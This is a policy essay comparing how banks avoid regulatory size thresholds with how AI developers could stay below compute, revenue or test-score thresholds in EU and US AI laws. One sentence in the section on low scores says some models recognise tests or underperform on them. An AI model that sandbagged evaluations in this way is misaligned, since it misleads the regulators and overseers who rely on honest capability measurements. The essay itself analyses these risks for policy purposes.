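A study for the Basel Committee addressed much of this doubt by comparing banks according to how close they were to the next bucket. A bank at 225 points has a strong reason to shrink at year-end, while one at 180 gains nothing from losing 10 points. Quiet markets at Christmas should affect both, so a larger drop at banks near the threshold would suggest that they were shrinking to avoid the higher bucket.

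Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, used confidential data on 70 banks from 2010 to 2022, covering about 97 percent of the world's over-the-counter derivatives. They compared 15 banks that were usually within 40 points below a boundary with 55 that were above one or further away. Before the surcharges began in 2016, both groups reduced their derivatives by about 5 percent at year-end. Afterwards, the year-end reduction stayed about the same at the 55 banks but grew at the other 15, to more than 20 percent in 2019.

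Naylor and colleagues attributed a dip of 8 percentage points to the rule, after allowing for differences such as size, business model and country. That dip is about €30 trillion of derivatives a year, or half of the total year-end fall.

The figure may be somewhat too high because the formula for the main measure, as printed, adds the fall before year-end to the rise afterwards without averaging them. A bank that goes from 100 to 90 and back to 100 therefore has a dip of 20 percent. Three alternative measures that do not double the dip gave effects of 6 to 8 percentage points, or about €21 trillion to €28 trillion. The conclusion holds even at the lower figure.

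The result also depends on which banks count as close to a boundary. Naylor and colleagues chose their range after seeing where the big dips were, and they found no clear effect with two of the five ranges they tried. Both of those ranges included many banks just above a boundary, which seem to window-dress less, and this plausibly explains the unclear results. The difference between the groups was clear in 2017, 2018 and 2019 but not in 2020 or 2021. By 2021 only seven banks were just below a boundary, down from 16 in 2017.

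The evidence was weaker for repurchase agreements, or repos. Banks cut them sharply at year-end, but Naylor and colleagues could not firmly tie the cuts to the surcharge. Their quarterly data may be too infrequent to capture loans that often last only a day or a week.

GFMA, IIF and ISDA, three trade bodies for banks and financial markets, said in their reply to the committee's 2024 consultation that they did not believe the proposal rested on robust evidence of window dressing. The ECB (2023) acknowledges that year-end figures reflect seasonal changes in demand. Taxes on banks and several other rules also use year-end figures, so a bank may have more than one reason to shrink in December.

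The industry's objection is a fair criticism of the simpler comparisons. It applies much less to the work of Naylor and colleagues, who attribute about half of the dip to other causes. The holidays cannot easily explain why only banks just below a boundary changed their behaviour in 2016.

### Smaller for a week or smaller for good

Regulators want some firms to shrink. Berry and colleagues describe the surcharges as an incentive for banks to lower the indicators used in their scores, which may make the financial system safer. GE Capital's asset sales reduced the danger that had led to its designation. Calling such sales evasion would discourage the change that designation was meant to produce.

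A bank that shrinks in December and grows back in January is as dangerous as before for most of the year. It may also cause trouble while it shrinks. If several large banks stop lending in the repo market in the same week, borrowers who rely on that market have to pay more or find money elsewhere.

Bunching is harder to judge. A bank that stays at $9.8 billion in assets is smaller than it would have been, and it hides nothing. But the benefit is slight, because a bank with $10.5 billion is hardly more dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) points out that when banks are ranked by size, each is only slightly larger than the next, and that there is no clear point at which a bank becomes systemically important. Loans the bank declines to make may also go to lenders outside the banking rules, where regulators can see less of the risk.

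Cancelling offsetting derivatives can be a lasting change or a temporary one. A bank that does it throughout the year has fewer contracts to untangle if it fails. If the bank instead cancels them in December and signs similar ones in January, the benefit lasts a few weeks. A regulator needs figures from more than one date to tell these cases apart.

### Averages instead of year-end values

The obvious remedy for window dressing is to average a bank's figures over the year. If a bank holds €100 billion of an asset for 51 weeks and cuts it to €80 billion for the last week, its year-end figure is €80 billion, but its average for the year is about €99.6 billion.

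| Figure the regulator uses | One dip, at year-end | A one-week dip before every reporting date |
|---|---|---|
| Year-end value | €80 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of four quarter-ends | €95 billion | €80 billion |
| Average of 12 month-ends | €98.3 billion | €80 billion |
| Daily average | €99.6 billion | No single date to aim for |

With quarterly figures, the bank can still report €80 billion if it shrinks for four weeks a year instead of one. With monthly figures, it has to shrink for 12 weeks, which costs more in lost business. With daily averages, it can report €80 billion only if it holds that much on average.

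Averaging has worked in a similar case. The leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. Some countries made banks calculate it from daily averages, while the EU let them use their quarter-end positions. A study that Naylor and colleagues cite found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end much more than banks in countries that required averages. In 2019 the Basel Committee told banks to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions.

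The Basel Committee proposed basing the G-SIB score on averages in March 2024. It considered averages of month-end, quarter-end and daily figures and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International. It discussed the replies that November (Basel Committee, 2024). It published final amendments on window dressing on 16 October 2026, more than two and a half years after the proposal. National authorities still have to write Basel standards into their own rules before banks must follow them.

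Averages are costly for banks, which need systems that can produce reliable figures far more often, including for assets with no market price. The trade press article *Basel war on window-dressing may smooth liquidity, at a price* warned that the change could calm repo markets at year-end but reduce the amount of business banks can take on. A bank that can no longer escape a higher surcharge by briefly shrinking must either hold more capital or do less business all year.

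The case for keeping year-end figures because of this second cost depends on whether the surcharge is set correctly. If it is, banks were previously holding too little capital for the business they did. If it is too high, it would be better for regulators to lower it openly than to let banks with flexible trading books avoid it.

The reporting burden is easier to reduce. The committee could ask for daily figures only for indicators that banks can easily change for a few days, and only from banks with a realistic chance of being on the list. Some indicators, such as payments, are already full-year totals, so a dip in December has little effect on them.

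### Counting several quarters

Dodd-Frank's rules measure bank size in different ways. As Alvero and colleagues explain, the stress test used a bank's average assets over four quarters, and the cap on card fees uses assets at the end of the calendar year. The consumer regulator uses the lowest of the last four quarters, so one quarter below $10 billion keeps a growing bank under the threshold.

The rule was stricter for banks already above that threshold in June 2011. They could leave only after four quarters in a row below $10 billion, so a brief dip would not release them. Requiring several quarters before a firm can leave seems a sensible way to reward lasting reductions in size. A similar delay before a firm becomes subject to the rule gives it more time to prepare, but also more chances to avoid the rule.

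### Smaller steps

Regulators can also weaken the incentive to stay below a threshold by adding the cost in steps as a bank grows. Suppose the $20 million in the first example is split into four steps of $5 million, at $10 billion, $12 billion, $14 billion and $16 billion in assets. A bank that would otherwise hold $11 billion now crosses the first threshold, because it pays $5 million to keep $10 million of profit. No bank gives up more than $0.5 billion in assets to stay below a step, compared with up to $2 billion under the single threshold.

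American regulators did something similar in 2019, when they replaced the single category of banks above $50 billion with four categories. Siedlarek and Wang (2026), in *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks*, studied 2016 to 2023 and found that the change reduced bunching. This is encouraging, but the new categories start at $100 billion, so many banks above $50 billion lost their extra duties. Some of them would have stopped bunching even if regulators had kept a single threshold and raised it.

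The Basel buckets are already graduated, but each step is large enough to be worth avoiding. In 2023 the Federal Reserve proposed setting the capital surcharge for the largest American banks in steps of 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.5. By staying below a step, a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets would then reduce its capital requirement by $1 billion instead of $5 billion.

Capital is easy to divide like this because it is an amount of money, but some duties, such as having a risk committee, are all-or-nothing. Regulators can only spread those duties over several thresholds, which makes the law longer and gives firms more thresholds to monitor.

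### Affiliates and evasion

A bank with $18 billion in assets cannot lower its total under Dodd-Frank's main size tests by splitting itself into two subsidiaries with $9 billion each, because those tests count everything under the top holding company. The G-SIB score also covers whole groups, and the Basel Committee tells banks to leave out transactions between their own subsidiaries, so a group cannot change its total by lending to itself.

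Ownership tests do not cover arrangements made by contract. For example, financial technology companies can issue debit cards through banks with less than $10 billion in assets, which are exempt from the cap on debit card fees. Such a company may have millions of customers, but it is not an affiliate of the bank, so its size does not count toward the threshold.

Supervisors can discourage window dressing by using their judgment. Naylor and colleagues found that banks just below a bucket boundary cut their derivatives much more than banks just above one. They suggest a possible explanation, which is that a bank above the boundary expects supervisors to put it back in the higher bucket if its score dips below. If that is right, the power to override a score changes banks' behaviour even when supervisors don't use it.

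A lender could try to escape designation by buying factories until less than 85 percent of its revenue and less than 85 percent of its assets were financial. Section 113(c) of Dodd-Frank lets FSOC bring such a company's financial activities under Federal Reserve supervision if the company is organised or operates in a way that evades the law.

The usual test, vote, hearing and court review still apply in evasion cases. FSOC used its ordinary power for all four of its designations, so no judge has decided how much evidence of evasion it would need. Evasion could be difficult to show, because a company that buys a factory can usually give a business reason for the purchase.

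Section 117 avoids arguments about motive by using a date in the past. It applies to companies that owned a bank, had at least $50 billion in assets on 1 January 2010 and took part in the government's bank rescue programme. If such a company gives up its bank, it remains under the Federal Reserve as though FSOC had designated it. Lawyers nicknamed this the "Hotel California" rule. It stopped Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, which became bank holding companies during the crisis, from leaving Federal Reserve supervision by giving up that status afterwards.

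The cutoff date in section 117 came before Congress passed the act in July 2010, so no company could shrink in time to escape. A company can appeal to FSOC, however, and Zions, a Utah regional bank, did so successfully in 2018 when it merged its holding company into its bank. Appeals are necessary because a firm that was dangerous in 2010 may not be dangerous years later. The fixed date also means that a company that has grown large since 2010 can give up its bank without falling under section 117.

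## How AI developers could stay below a threshold

A bank usually has to shrink to stay below a threshold, even if only for a week in December. An AI developer may be able to keep its compute count, revenue or test scores low without making its model any less capable.

### Has any developer done this?

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes four techniques that reduce training compute while keeping or improving a model's abilities. It calls these potential loopholes and gives no example of a developer using one to avoid a law. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, warns that developers might stop training at the threshold, but it doesn't name a case either. There seems to be no publicly known case of a developer holding down its compute, revenue or test scores because of a legal threshold.

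The closest documented case involves the chip maker Nvidia. In October 2022, the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for computing performance and one for the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the same computing performance but a data speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600, which put it below the second threshold. A year later, regulators dropped the data-speed test and restricted the A800 too.

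Avoidance by AI developers would be hard to detect. Alvero and colleagues used about 40,000 observations to show that banks cluster below $10 billion. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted only about 20 models that appeared to exceed 10²⁵ operations and none known to exceed 10²⁶. Many developers also do not publish their totals. A few models just below a threshold could easily be there by chance.

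Avoidance may also be rare because developers have little to gain from it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million. In California, a developer that crosses this threshold but has revenue below $500 million must publish short reports and notify the state of serious incidents. Few companies would weaken such an expensive model to avoid these duties. The incentive would be much stronger if crossing the threshold could delay a release by months.

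### Less training compute for the same ability

Lawmakers have done most to deal with post-training, the work that improves a model after its main training run. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The EU, the three states and the FRONTIER Act all count it. The EU also treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model, so releasing a new version does not reset the count. This resembles the rule that a bank must count all its subsidiaries together.

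Distillation is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which gives it much of the teacher's ability. In experiments that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best students matched ordinary models while using 60 percent less training compute. If the same saving were possible at the frontier, a model that would normally need 2 × 10²⁶ operations would need only 8 × 10²⁵, which is below the American thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that such experiments were not designed to measure these savings, so the real figure could be quite different.

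The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require the provider of a student model to count the compute used to generate private training data, even data it later discards, but not the compute used to train the teacher. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third of what training takes. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters writes 2 trillion tokens, and a student with 100 billion parameters trains on 10 trillion tokens, including the teacher's 2 trillion. Generating the data takes 2 × 10²⁴ operations and training the student takes 6 × 10²⁴. The total of 8 × 10²⁴ is below the EU threshold, however much compute went into training the teacher.

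There is a good reason to leave out the compute used to train the teacher: counting it would put every student of a very large model over the threshold, including weak ones that run on a phone. The Commission can still designate an unusually capable student under Annex XIII. The definitions in New York's law and the FRONTIER Act do not mention compute used to generate data, so a developer could lower its total under them by shifting compute from training to generating data.

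The first version of New York's RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, counted a distilled model as a frontier model if its teacher model was one and its own compute cost more than $5 million. The amendments of March 2026 removed this clause and aligned the definition with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A bill proposed in Arizona has a clause similar to the one New York removed.

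The financial counterpart is FSOC's rule that a designation passes to a nonbank that buys most of a designated company's assets. But a sale takes those assets away from the seller, whereas any number of AI models can be trained on the outputs of one frontier model. Developers may even do this by accident, because web pages used for training now contain a lot of text written by AI models.

The clause also had gaps. As introduced, the bill in the New York State Senate defined distillation as supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, so it might have missed a teacher that only graded the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. The student also had to be smaller than the teacher and have similar abilities, so a regulator would have needed to test both models. And because the teacher itself had to exceed 10²⁶ operations, a student of a student would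 not have been covered. Removing the clause was still a loss, because nothing replaced it.

Test-time compute, which a model uses while answering, does not count towards any of the compute thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount can, within limits, make up for training with about 100 times less compute. Each answer then costs much more, but someone planning a serious attack may need only a few good answers. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such techniques weaken the link between training compute and ability, which these laws rely on.

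Developers can fall below a threshold without trying to evade the law. Companies distil models mainly because small ones are cheaper to run, and they look for better training methods because compute is expensive. Maldonado points out in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that models with identical abilities may therefore end up under different rules. Section 113(c) of Dodd-Frank deals with companies that evade the law, but a similar clause for AI would not reach a developer that got below the threshold through good engineering, even though its model would be just as dangerous as one whose developer had set out to avoid the law.

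### Models that pass through several hands

Several companies could each train part of a model so that each stays below the threshold. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, defines a "person" to include a joint venture or a group acting in concert, so partners cannot easily count their parts of the training separately. In the EU, if developers merge several trained models into one, the compute used to train all of them counts toward the threshold. If a consortium releases a model there, its coordinator is usually the provider. Financial regulators similarly treat a banking group as one firm, but these AI rules also cover some partnerships without common ownership.

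Rules based on training compute work less well when companies develop a model one after another without coordinating. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and publishes its weights, and an unconnected company then trains it further with another 2 × 10²⁵. The resulting model has used 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which makes it a frontier model in New York. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Read literally, that definition covers neither company. By contrast, a bank that buys another bank adds the other's assets to its own total.

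The EU has a similar problem at its lower threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the modification 2 × 10²⁴, the total exceeds 10²⁵, but the second company has used only 22 percent of the original compute. The Commission could still treat it as the provider if the model's abilities had changed significantly, because the one-third test is only indicative.

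The table shows how much training compute another company would have to add to a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations before the company took on a frontier developer's duties, or their equivalent.

| Rule | Compute the second company must add |
|---|---|
| EU guidelines | More than 4 × 10²⁵ |
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | At least 3 × 10²⁵, at a cost above $10 million |
| Pistillo and Villalobos's proposal | More than 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
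| New York's RAISE Act | Apparently more than 10²⁶ |
| FRONTIER Act | Unclear, possibly any amount |

The FRONTIER Act is unclear because its count includes both the original training run and later changes to "a preceding foundation model", without requiring that the same company did both. Someone who made a small change to a frontier model might therefore qualify as having trained one.

Pistillo and Villalobos propose counting fine-tuning once it exceeds 15 percent of the original training compute. They derived this figure from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's error rate to its compute. By their calculation, 14.4 percent more compute lowers the error rate by 2 percent, about the smallest improvement they could reliably distinguish from noise. The 15 percent figure is better supported than one third, but it is based on general ability, and a smaller amount of training on narrow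 material could make a model much better at one dangerous task.

### Can anyone check the compute?

Providers in the EU estimate their own compute, and the guidelines accept an error of up to 30 percent of the reported figure. A provider that reports 8 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The same is possible for any reported figure above about 7.7 × 10²⁴. Some tolerance is sensible because providers must make the first estimate before training starts, but the Commission could ask for a more precise figure once training ends.

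A false report would be harder to deal with than an imprecise one. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that neither the EU nor the US had an independent technical way to check reported compute or detect unreported training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes between checking that a company's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete. Completeness is harder to check because an inspector has to look for what the company has not declared.

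Ansari considers some tools ready for use. Cloud companies already keep billing records that show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but no company sees what its customers do elsewhere. Software has identified AI training from power use and other signals with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it on customers trying to disguise their work. Inspectors can visit data centres, but this takes a lot of staff. Counters built into chips would give better evidence, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common enough.

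*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that developers may learn to train dangerous models across many small groups of chips that nobody monitors.

Banking regulators have the advantage of collecting figures from firms both above and below the threshold, which requires no new technology. The EU does something similar for AI. Providers of smaller general-purpose models, usually those trained with more than 10²³ operations, must document their training and give the Commission the record on request, though open-source providers are usually exempt. In Illinois, the audits apply only to large frontier developers, so a company that wrongly reports itself below the threshold also avoids being audited.

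### Revenue, spending and internal use

California, New York and Illinois measure revenue over the previous calendar year, so a developer could stay below the threshold by delaying revenue. Suppose a developer is about to end the year with $510 million in revenue and moves a $20 million payment from December to January. It reports $490 million and avoids the heavier duties for all of the next year. Under the FRONTIER Act's rolling 36-month window, the same delay would postpone the duties by one month at most.

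The rolling window is a good defence against the AI equivalent of window dressing, and is closer to the averages that the Basel Committee now wants than to a year-end figure. It also responds faster to growth than California's test, under which a developer whose revenue rises from $100 million to $2 billion in a single year would not become "large" until the following January, even if it delayed no payments.

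The window does not close the bill's gap for laboratories that sell almost nothing. Spending is also harder to define than revenue. If a cloud company gives a developer chips in exchange for shares, the developer might dispute how much it has spent.

All these laws count affiliates, so a developer can't stay below a threshold by moving sales to a subsidiary. New York's law covers direct and indirect control, which avoids the apparent drafting error in the federal bill. It also requires large developers to disclose their owners, down to holdings of 5 percent if the company is private, which helps officials find affiliates. But an independent company could sell access to a model, keep most of the revenue and pay the developer a small fee. An ownership test would not cover this arrangement, just as it does not cover arrangements in which small banks issue debit cards for financial technology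 companies.

Internal use matters most in the EU, because a provider's duties depend on placing a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines count a model used only inside a company as placed on the market if it is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects people's rights in the EU. A model that only helps its developer do research might not qualify. American law avoids this gap because a developer can become a frontier developer by starting to train a model, even if it does not plan to release the model. New York also requires large developers to send officials regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The Basel Committee similarly included some commitments that do not appear on a bank's balance sheet.

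### Getting a low score

A capability trigger would apply to a model however little compute it used, but the developer could try to influence the test, most simply through weak elicitation. It could also run several tests and report only the reassuring results, or submit a different version of the model from the one it plans to release.

In April 2025, Meta reached second place in a popular chatbot ranking with an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released to the public. Meta had commercial reasons to want a high score, whereas a developer near a legal threshold might want a low one. No developer is known to have done something similar to avoid a legal duty, but few laws have yet given developers a reason to try.

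Some models also recognise tests or underperform on them, so a score can understate what a model can do even if the developer is honest.

Banks have had more opportunity to influence their own measurements. Many large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and lower estimates mean they need less capital. The Basel Committee found that these estimates varied too much between banks, so in 2017 it decided that a bank's total risk-weighted assets may not fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard formulas give. An AI regulator could similarly have an outside team run a standard set of tests, and use the team's result whenever it was higher than the developer's. This would protect against weak testing by the developer, but not against weaknesses in the standard tests.

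Executive Order 14409 goes further by having the government do the testing. But a developer can decline to take part, and the public has no way under the order to know whether the NSA tests the version customers get.

A developer could also release a capable system in parts. It might submit a model without tools, then add software that lets the model search for security flaws and run code. Neither part would reach the threshold alone. Caputo points out that the AI Act covers "models", which fits poorly when the danger comes from the larger systems built around them. The House of Representatives bill partly addresses this. If a feature added to a frontier model calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, it counts as a substantial modification, and the developer must publish a new report. But this rule applies only to models that have already crossed the compute threshold.

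The Commission has also ruled out letting a provider escape systemic-risk status by showing that its safeguards make a capable model safe. Similarly, good management does not lower a bank's Basel score.

### The burden on small developers

The main objection to strict anti-evasion rules is that they would cover many people who are not trying to evade anything. Pistillo and Villalobos reported more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Most of the developers who made them could not afford an audit or a safety team. A European Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* argued that businesses making small changes should not face the full set of duties. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the one-third test will exclude most fine-tuning.

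This is a strong argument against counting every modification, but setting a minimum size would address much of it. By Pistillo and Villalobos's cost figures, fine-tuning past their 15 percent limit would cost more than $15 million for a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. New York's old clause left out distilled models whose compute cost $5 million or less. Either rule would have spared students, hobbyists and most small companies. The EU also limits the duties of those who modify ordinary general-purpose models, who have to document only their own changes.

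A minimum size works less well when a small change adds a dangerous ability. Pistillo and Villalobos cite a training method that greatly improved performance on some tasks using 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. A threshold low enough to catch such changes would again cover thousands of small developers.

It would be more practical to require the original developer, before it publishes the weights, to test how others could modify its model. That developer has the staff and money to do so, and unlike the people who later download the model, it can still decide not to publish.

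## How thresholds age and who may change them

A threshold can stop working even if nobody tries to avoid it. Banks grow with the economy, and AI developers learn to get more out of the same compute. A threshold that was appropriate when lawmakers set it can therefore be badly wrong a few years later. Someone then has to change it, and the new threshold may also be wrong.

### From $50 billion to $250 billion

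Dodd-Frank's $50 billion asset threshold for large banks lasted eight years. In 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let the Federal Reserve apply stricter standards to banks with at least $100 billion where it saw a need. In 2019 the Federal Reserve used this power to set rules for banks starting at $100 billion that are lighter than those for the largest banks.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's 2014 paper *Raising the Bank “SIFI Threshold” Would Make the Financial System Safer* makes much of the case for the higher threshold. Of the 37 banks then above $50 billion, 22 were below $250 billion. Those 22 were on average a tenth of the size of the six largest banks, and combined they were about as big as the largest one. Most took deposits and made loans in one part of the country. Compliance costs are largely fixed, so they were a greater burden for these banks than for the largest ones,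 and supervising the smaller banks left less time for those that could do the most damage. The think tank found it "difficult to imagine" that the collapse of any single bank below $250 billion would harm the whole system.

It proposed $250 billion only as a rebuttable presumption, which a bank above the threshold could contest before FSOC, and FSOC could add a bank below it. Congress adopted the higher threshold but gave the discretion over smaller banks to the Federal Reserve.

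### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology and life-science companies, had just over $50 billion in assets at the start of 2018, so it was reaching the old threshold just as Congress raised it. When the bank failed in March 2023, it had about $209 billion, or $212 billion including its parent company.

The Federal Reserve's review, published that spring, listed the bank's directors and managers first among the causes. They had used deposits that customers could withdraw at any time to buy long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. The review listed supervisors next, who had 31 open complaints about the bank, roughly three times as many as at similar banks, but did not lower its ratings until August 2022. They then spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement agreement, and the bank failed before they delivered it.

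The review also blamed the looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for large-bank supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which delayed closer scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours fell by more than 40 percent between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank grew rapidly. Once it qualified as a large bank, its supervisory team went from about eight people to 20.

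Even then, the stricter rules arrived slowly. The $100 billion test used average assets over four quarters, which makes window dressing harder but lags behind a fast-growing firm. A bank that adds $15 billion every quarter has $122.5 billion by the time its average reaches $100 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's average crossed the threshold in June 2021, and long transition periods followed. Its first Federal Reserve stress test was due in 2024, a year after it failed.

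Under the old rules, according to the review, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and about 17 percent short in February 2023. Filling that gap would not have been enough to survive the run. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion on 9 March, and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day, together about 85 percent of all deposits. More plausibly, a visible shortfall would have forced the bank to change course months earlier. But the full liquidity rule had applied only to banks with $250 billion in assets or $10 billion of foreign exposure, and the review acknowledges that the bank might have managed its size and foreign business to stay outside it.

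The Federal Reserve's inspector general later took a different view of the threshold. According to Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, the inspector general blamed the 2018 change only for weak supervision while the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and did not blame a less assertive culture. On this account, examiners had too little experience of large banks and spent too few hours on this one. Davis Polk argues that tightening the rules for every bank above $100 billion would therefore not prevent another such failure, and would push mid-sized banks to merge to afford the cost. Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Federal Reserve loosened its rules, said he had told staff to concentrate on the same interest-rate and liquidity risks that they missed.

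The argument over Silicon Valley Bank's collapse continues. Michelle Bowman, who now holds Quarles's old post, called it "a failure of supervision and a failure of bank management" (Schroeder, 2026, *Fed's Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway*). The Federal Reserve's *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures* describes the first review as rushed and limited in scope. In a June letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), lawmakers objected that the consulting firm hired for the new review appeared to have deep connections to Quarles.

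We can't tell from one failure how much each cause contributed. But the higher threshold was partly to blame even on the inspector general's narrower account, because examiners missed the bank's poor liquidity management in March 2019, when the bank was in the size range that Congress had just exempted. The failure also disproved the prediction that no bank below $250 billion could threaten the system, since the government felt it had to guarantee all the bank's deposits. The 2014 proposal would at least have let FSOC add such a bank, if its members had noticed the danger in time.

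### Tying bank thresholds to the economy

A threshold continues to age after regulators raise it. *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals by Governor Christopher J. Waller* (2026) gives the example of Bank of America, which was the world's largest bank in 1930 with $6 billion in assets. A bank with $6 billion today is a community bank. Waller, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, argues that a bank's importance depends on its size relative to the economy, so regulators should index thresholds to nominal GDP, the value of everything the economy produces at current prices. He considers a consumer price index a poor substitute because it leaves out real growth and gives about half its weight to housing, transport and food.

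The choice of index matters more each year. Suppose prices rise by 2.5 percent a year and real output by 2 percent. After ten years, a $100 billion threshold would be $128 billion if indexed to prices and $156 billion if indexed to nominal GDP. A bank that started at $90 billion and grew as fast as nominal GDP would have $140 billion. It would cross the price-indexed threshold and face stricter rules, although its share of the economy had not changed.

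American regulators have moved quickly towards indexing. Mondres (2026), in *End the static around bank asset thresholds*, an article for the American Bankers Association, lists several steps:

- In November 2025 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted a final rule that adjusts and indexes a number of thresholds for community banks.
- In March 2026 regulators proposed new capital rules with indexed thresholds.
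- In June the FDIC proposed raising the threshold for banks' failure plans from $50 billion to $100 billion, and the line between small and large banks for deposit insurance from $10 billion to $30 billion. Both would then rise with inflation.
- By September the House had passed the Main Street Capital Access Act, which would make regulators study and update many thresholds.

The Federal Reserve may go further. In January Bowman suggested adjusting its size categories for growth in nominal GDP. This would raise the thresholds by 41.8 percent and move five banks out of the category that starts at $250 billion, according to *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*. In October she announced plans to raise the size at which tougher standards apply to banks, Berry (2026) reported in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*. At the start of December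 the Federal Reserve was also considering adjusting the fixed dollar thresholds in its own rules every five years, EconoTimes reported.

The surcharge for the largest banks shows that indexing leaves open how much past growth to correct for. The Federal Reserve's March proposal would index the coefficients in method 2, the second American score, after a one-time cut to make up for past growth. PolicyRisk (2026), a site that summarises regulations, gives the cut as a factor of 1.2, which matches how far method 2 scores have outgrown method 1 scores since the end of 2019. The largest banks want a larger cut, and the Financial Services Forum's *The 2026 GSIB Surcharge Proposal* argues for adjusting for all of the 91 percent growth in the economy since 2012.

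A bank with a method 2 score of 600 now has a surcharge of 3 percent. Leaving aside the separate changes to the funding measure and the width of the steps, dividing its score by 1.2 gives 500 and a surcharge of 2.5 percent, while dividing by 1.91 gives 314 and a surcharge of 1.5 percent. If the bank has $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, the choice of starting year changes its capital requirement by $10 billion. Opponents of any cut argue that these banks would now do more damage if they failed, so their requirements should rise. An index preserves an earlier judgment about risk, including any mistakes in it.

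### Compute thresholds drift both ways

Bank thresholds age predictably, because growth and inflation gradually bring in more banks. A compute threshold also covers more models as developers spend more on training. But it misses a growing number of capable models too, because better methods achieve the same ability with less compute.

When President Biden's 2023 executive order introduced the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, no model on the market had crossed it. Maldonado reports that Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025, and that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The number would almost double every year between 2027 and 2030.

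This is less burdensome than it sounds, because the American laws place their heaviest duties on developers rather than on individual models. A company with ten frontier models must publish ten release reports but can use one risk framework for all ten models. The 200 models might come from a few dozen companies, and those below the revenue thresholds would owe little. Still, a category meant for exceptional models becomes less useful when it includes hundreds of ordinary ones.

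Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI studied language models released between 2012 and 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, or fallen by nearly two-thirds each year. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, and the rate for today's models may well differ. The table applies this range to a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations.

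| How fast the compute needed falls | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 14 months | 5.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Threefold a year | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Halves every 5 months | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²³ |

If the compute needed for the capability falls by a factor of three each year, developers can train a model with it below the American thresholds almost immediately and below the EU's after about 25 months. These figures are for general performance, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous ability could fall faster or more slowly.

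No single new threshold can correct both kinds of drift. Between 2027 and 2030, lawmakers would have to raise the threshold to keep the count at about 30 models, but lower it about 27-fold to keep covering whatever 10²⁶ operations can achieve in 2027. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, call an error in both directions unfortunate but entirely plausible.

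An early draft of California's SB 1047, the bill vetoed in 2024, tried to account for more efficient training by adding a second test. It would also have covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform as well as a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in 2024. This fixed the level of ability and let the compute threshold fall. But applying the test would have meant working out how well a typical 2024 model of that size performed, and 2024 benchmarks are of little use once most models get nearly full marks. After objections that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the test with a minimum training cost of $100 million, according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI. A model then had to exceed both the compute and the cost thresholds, so the bill would have covered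 fewer of the models above 10²⁶ operations as chips became cheaper.

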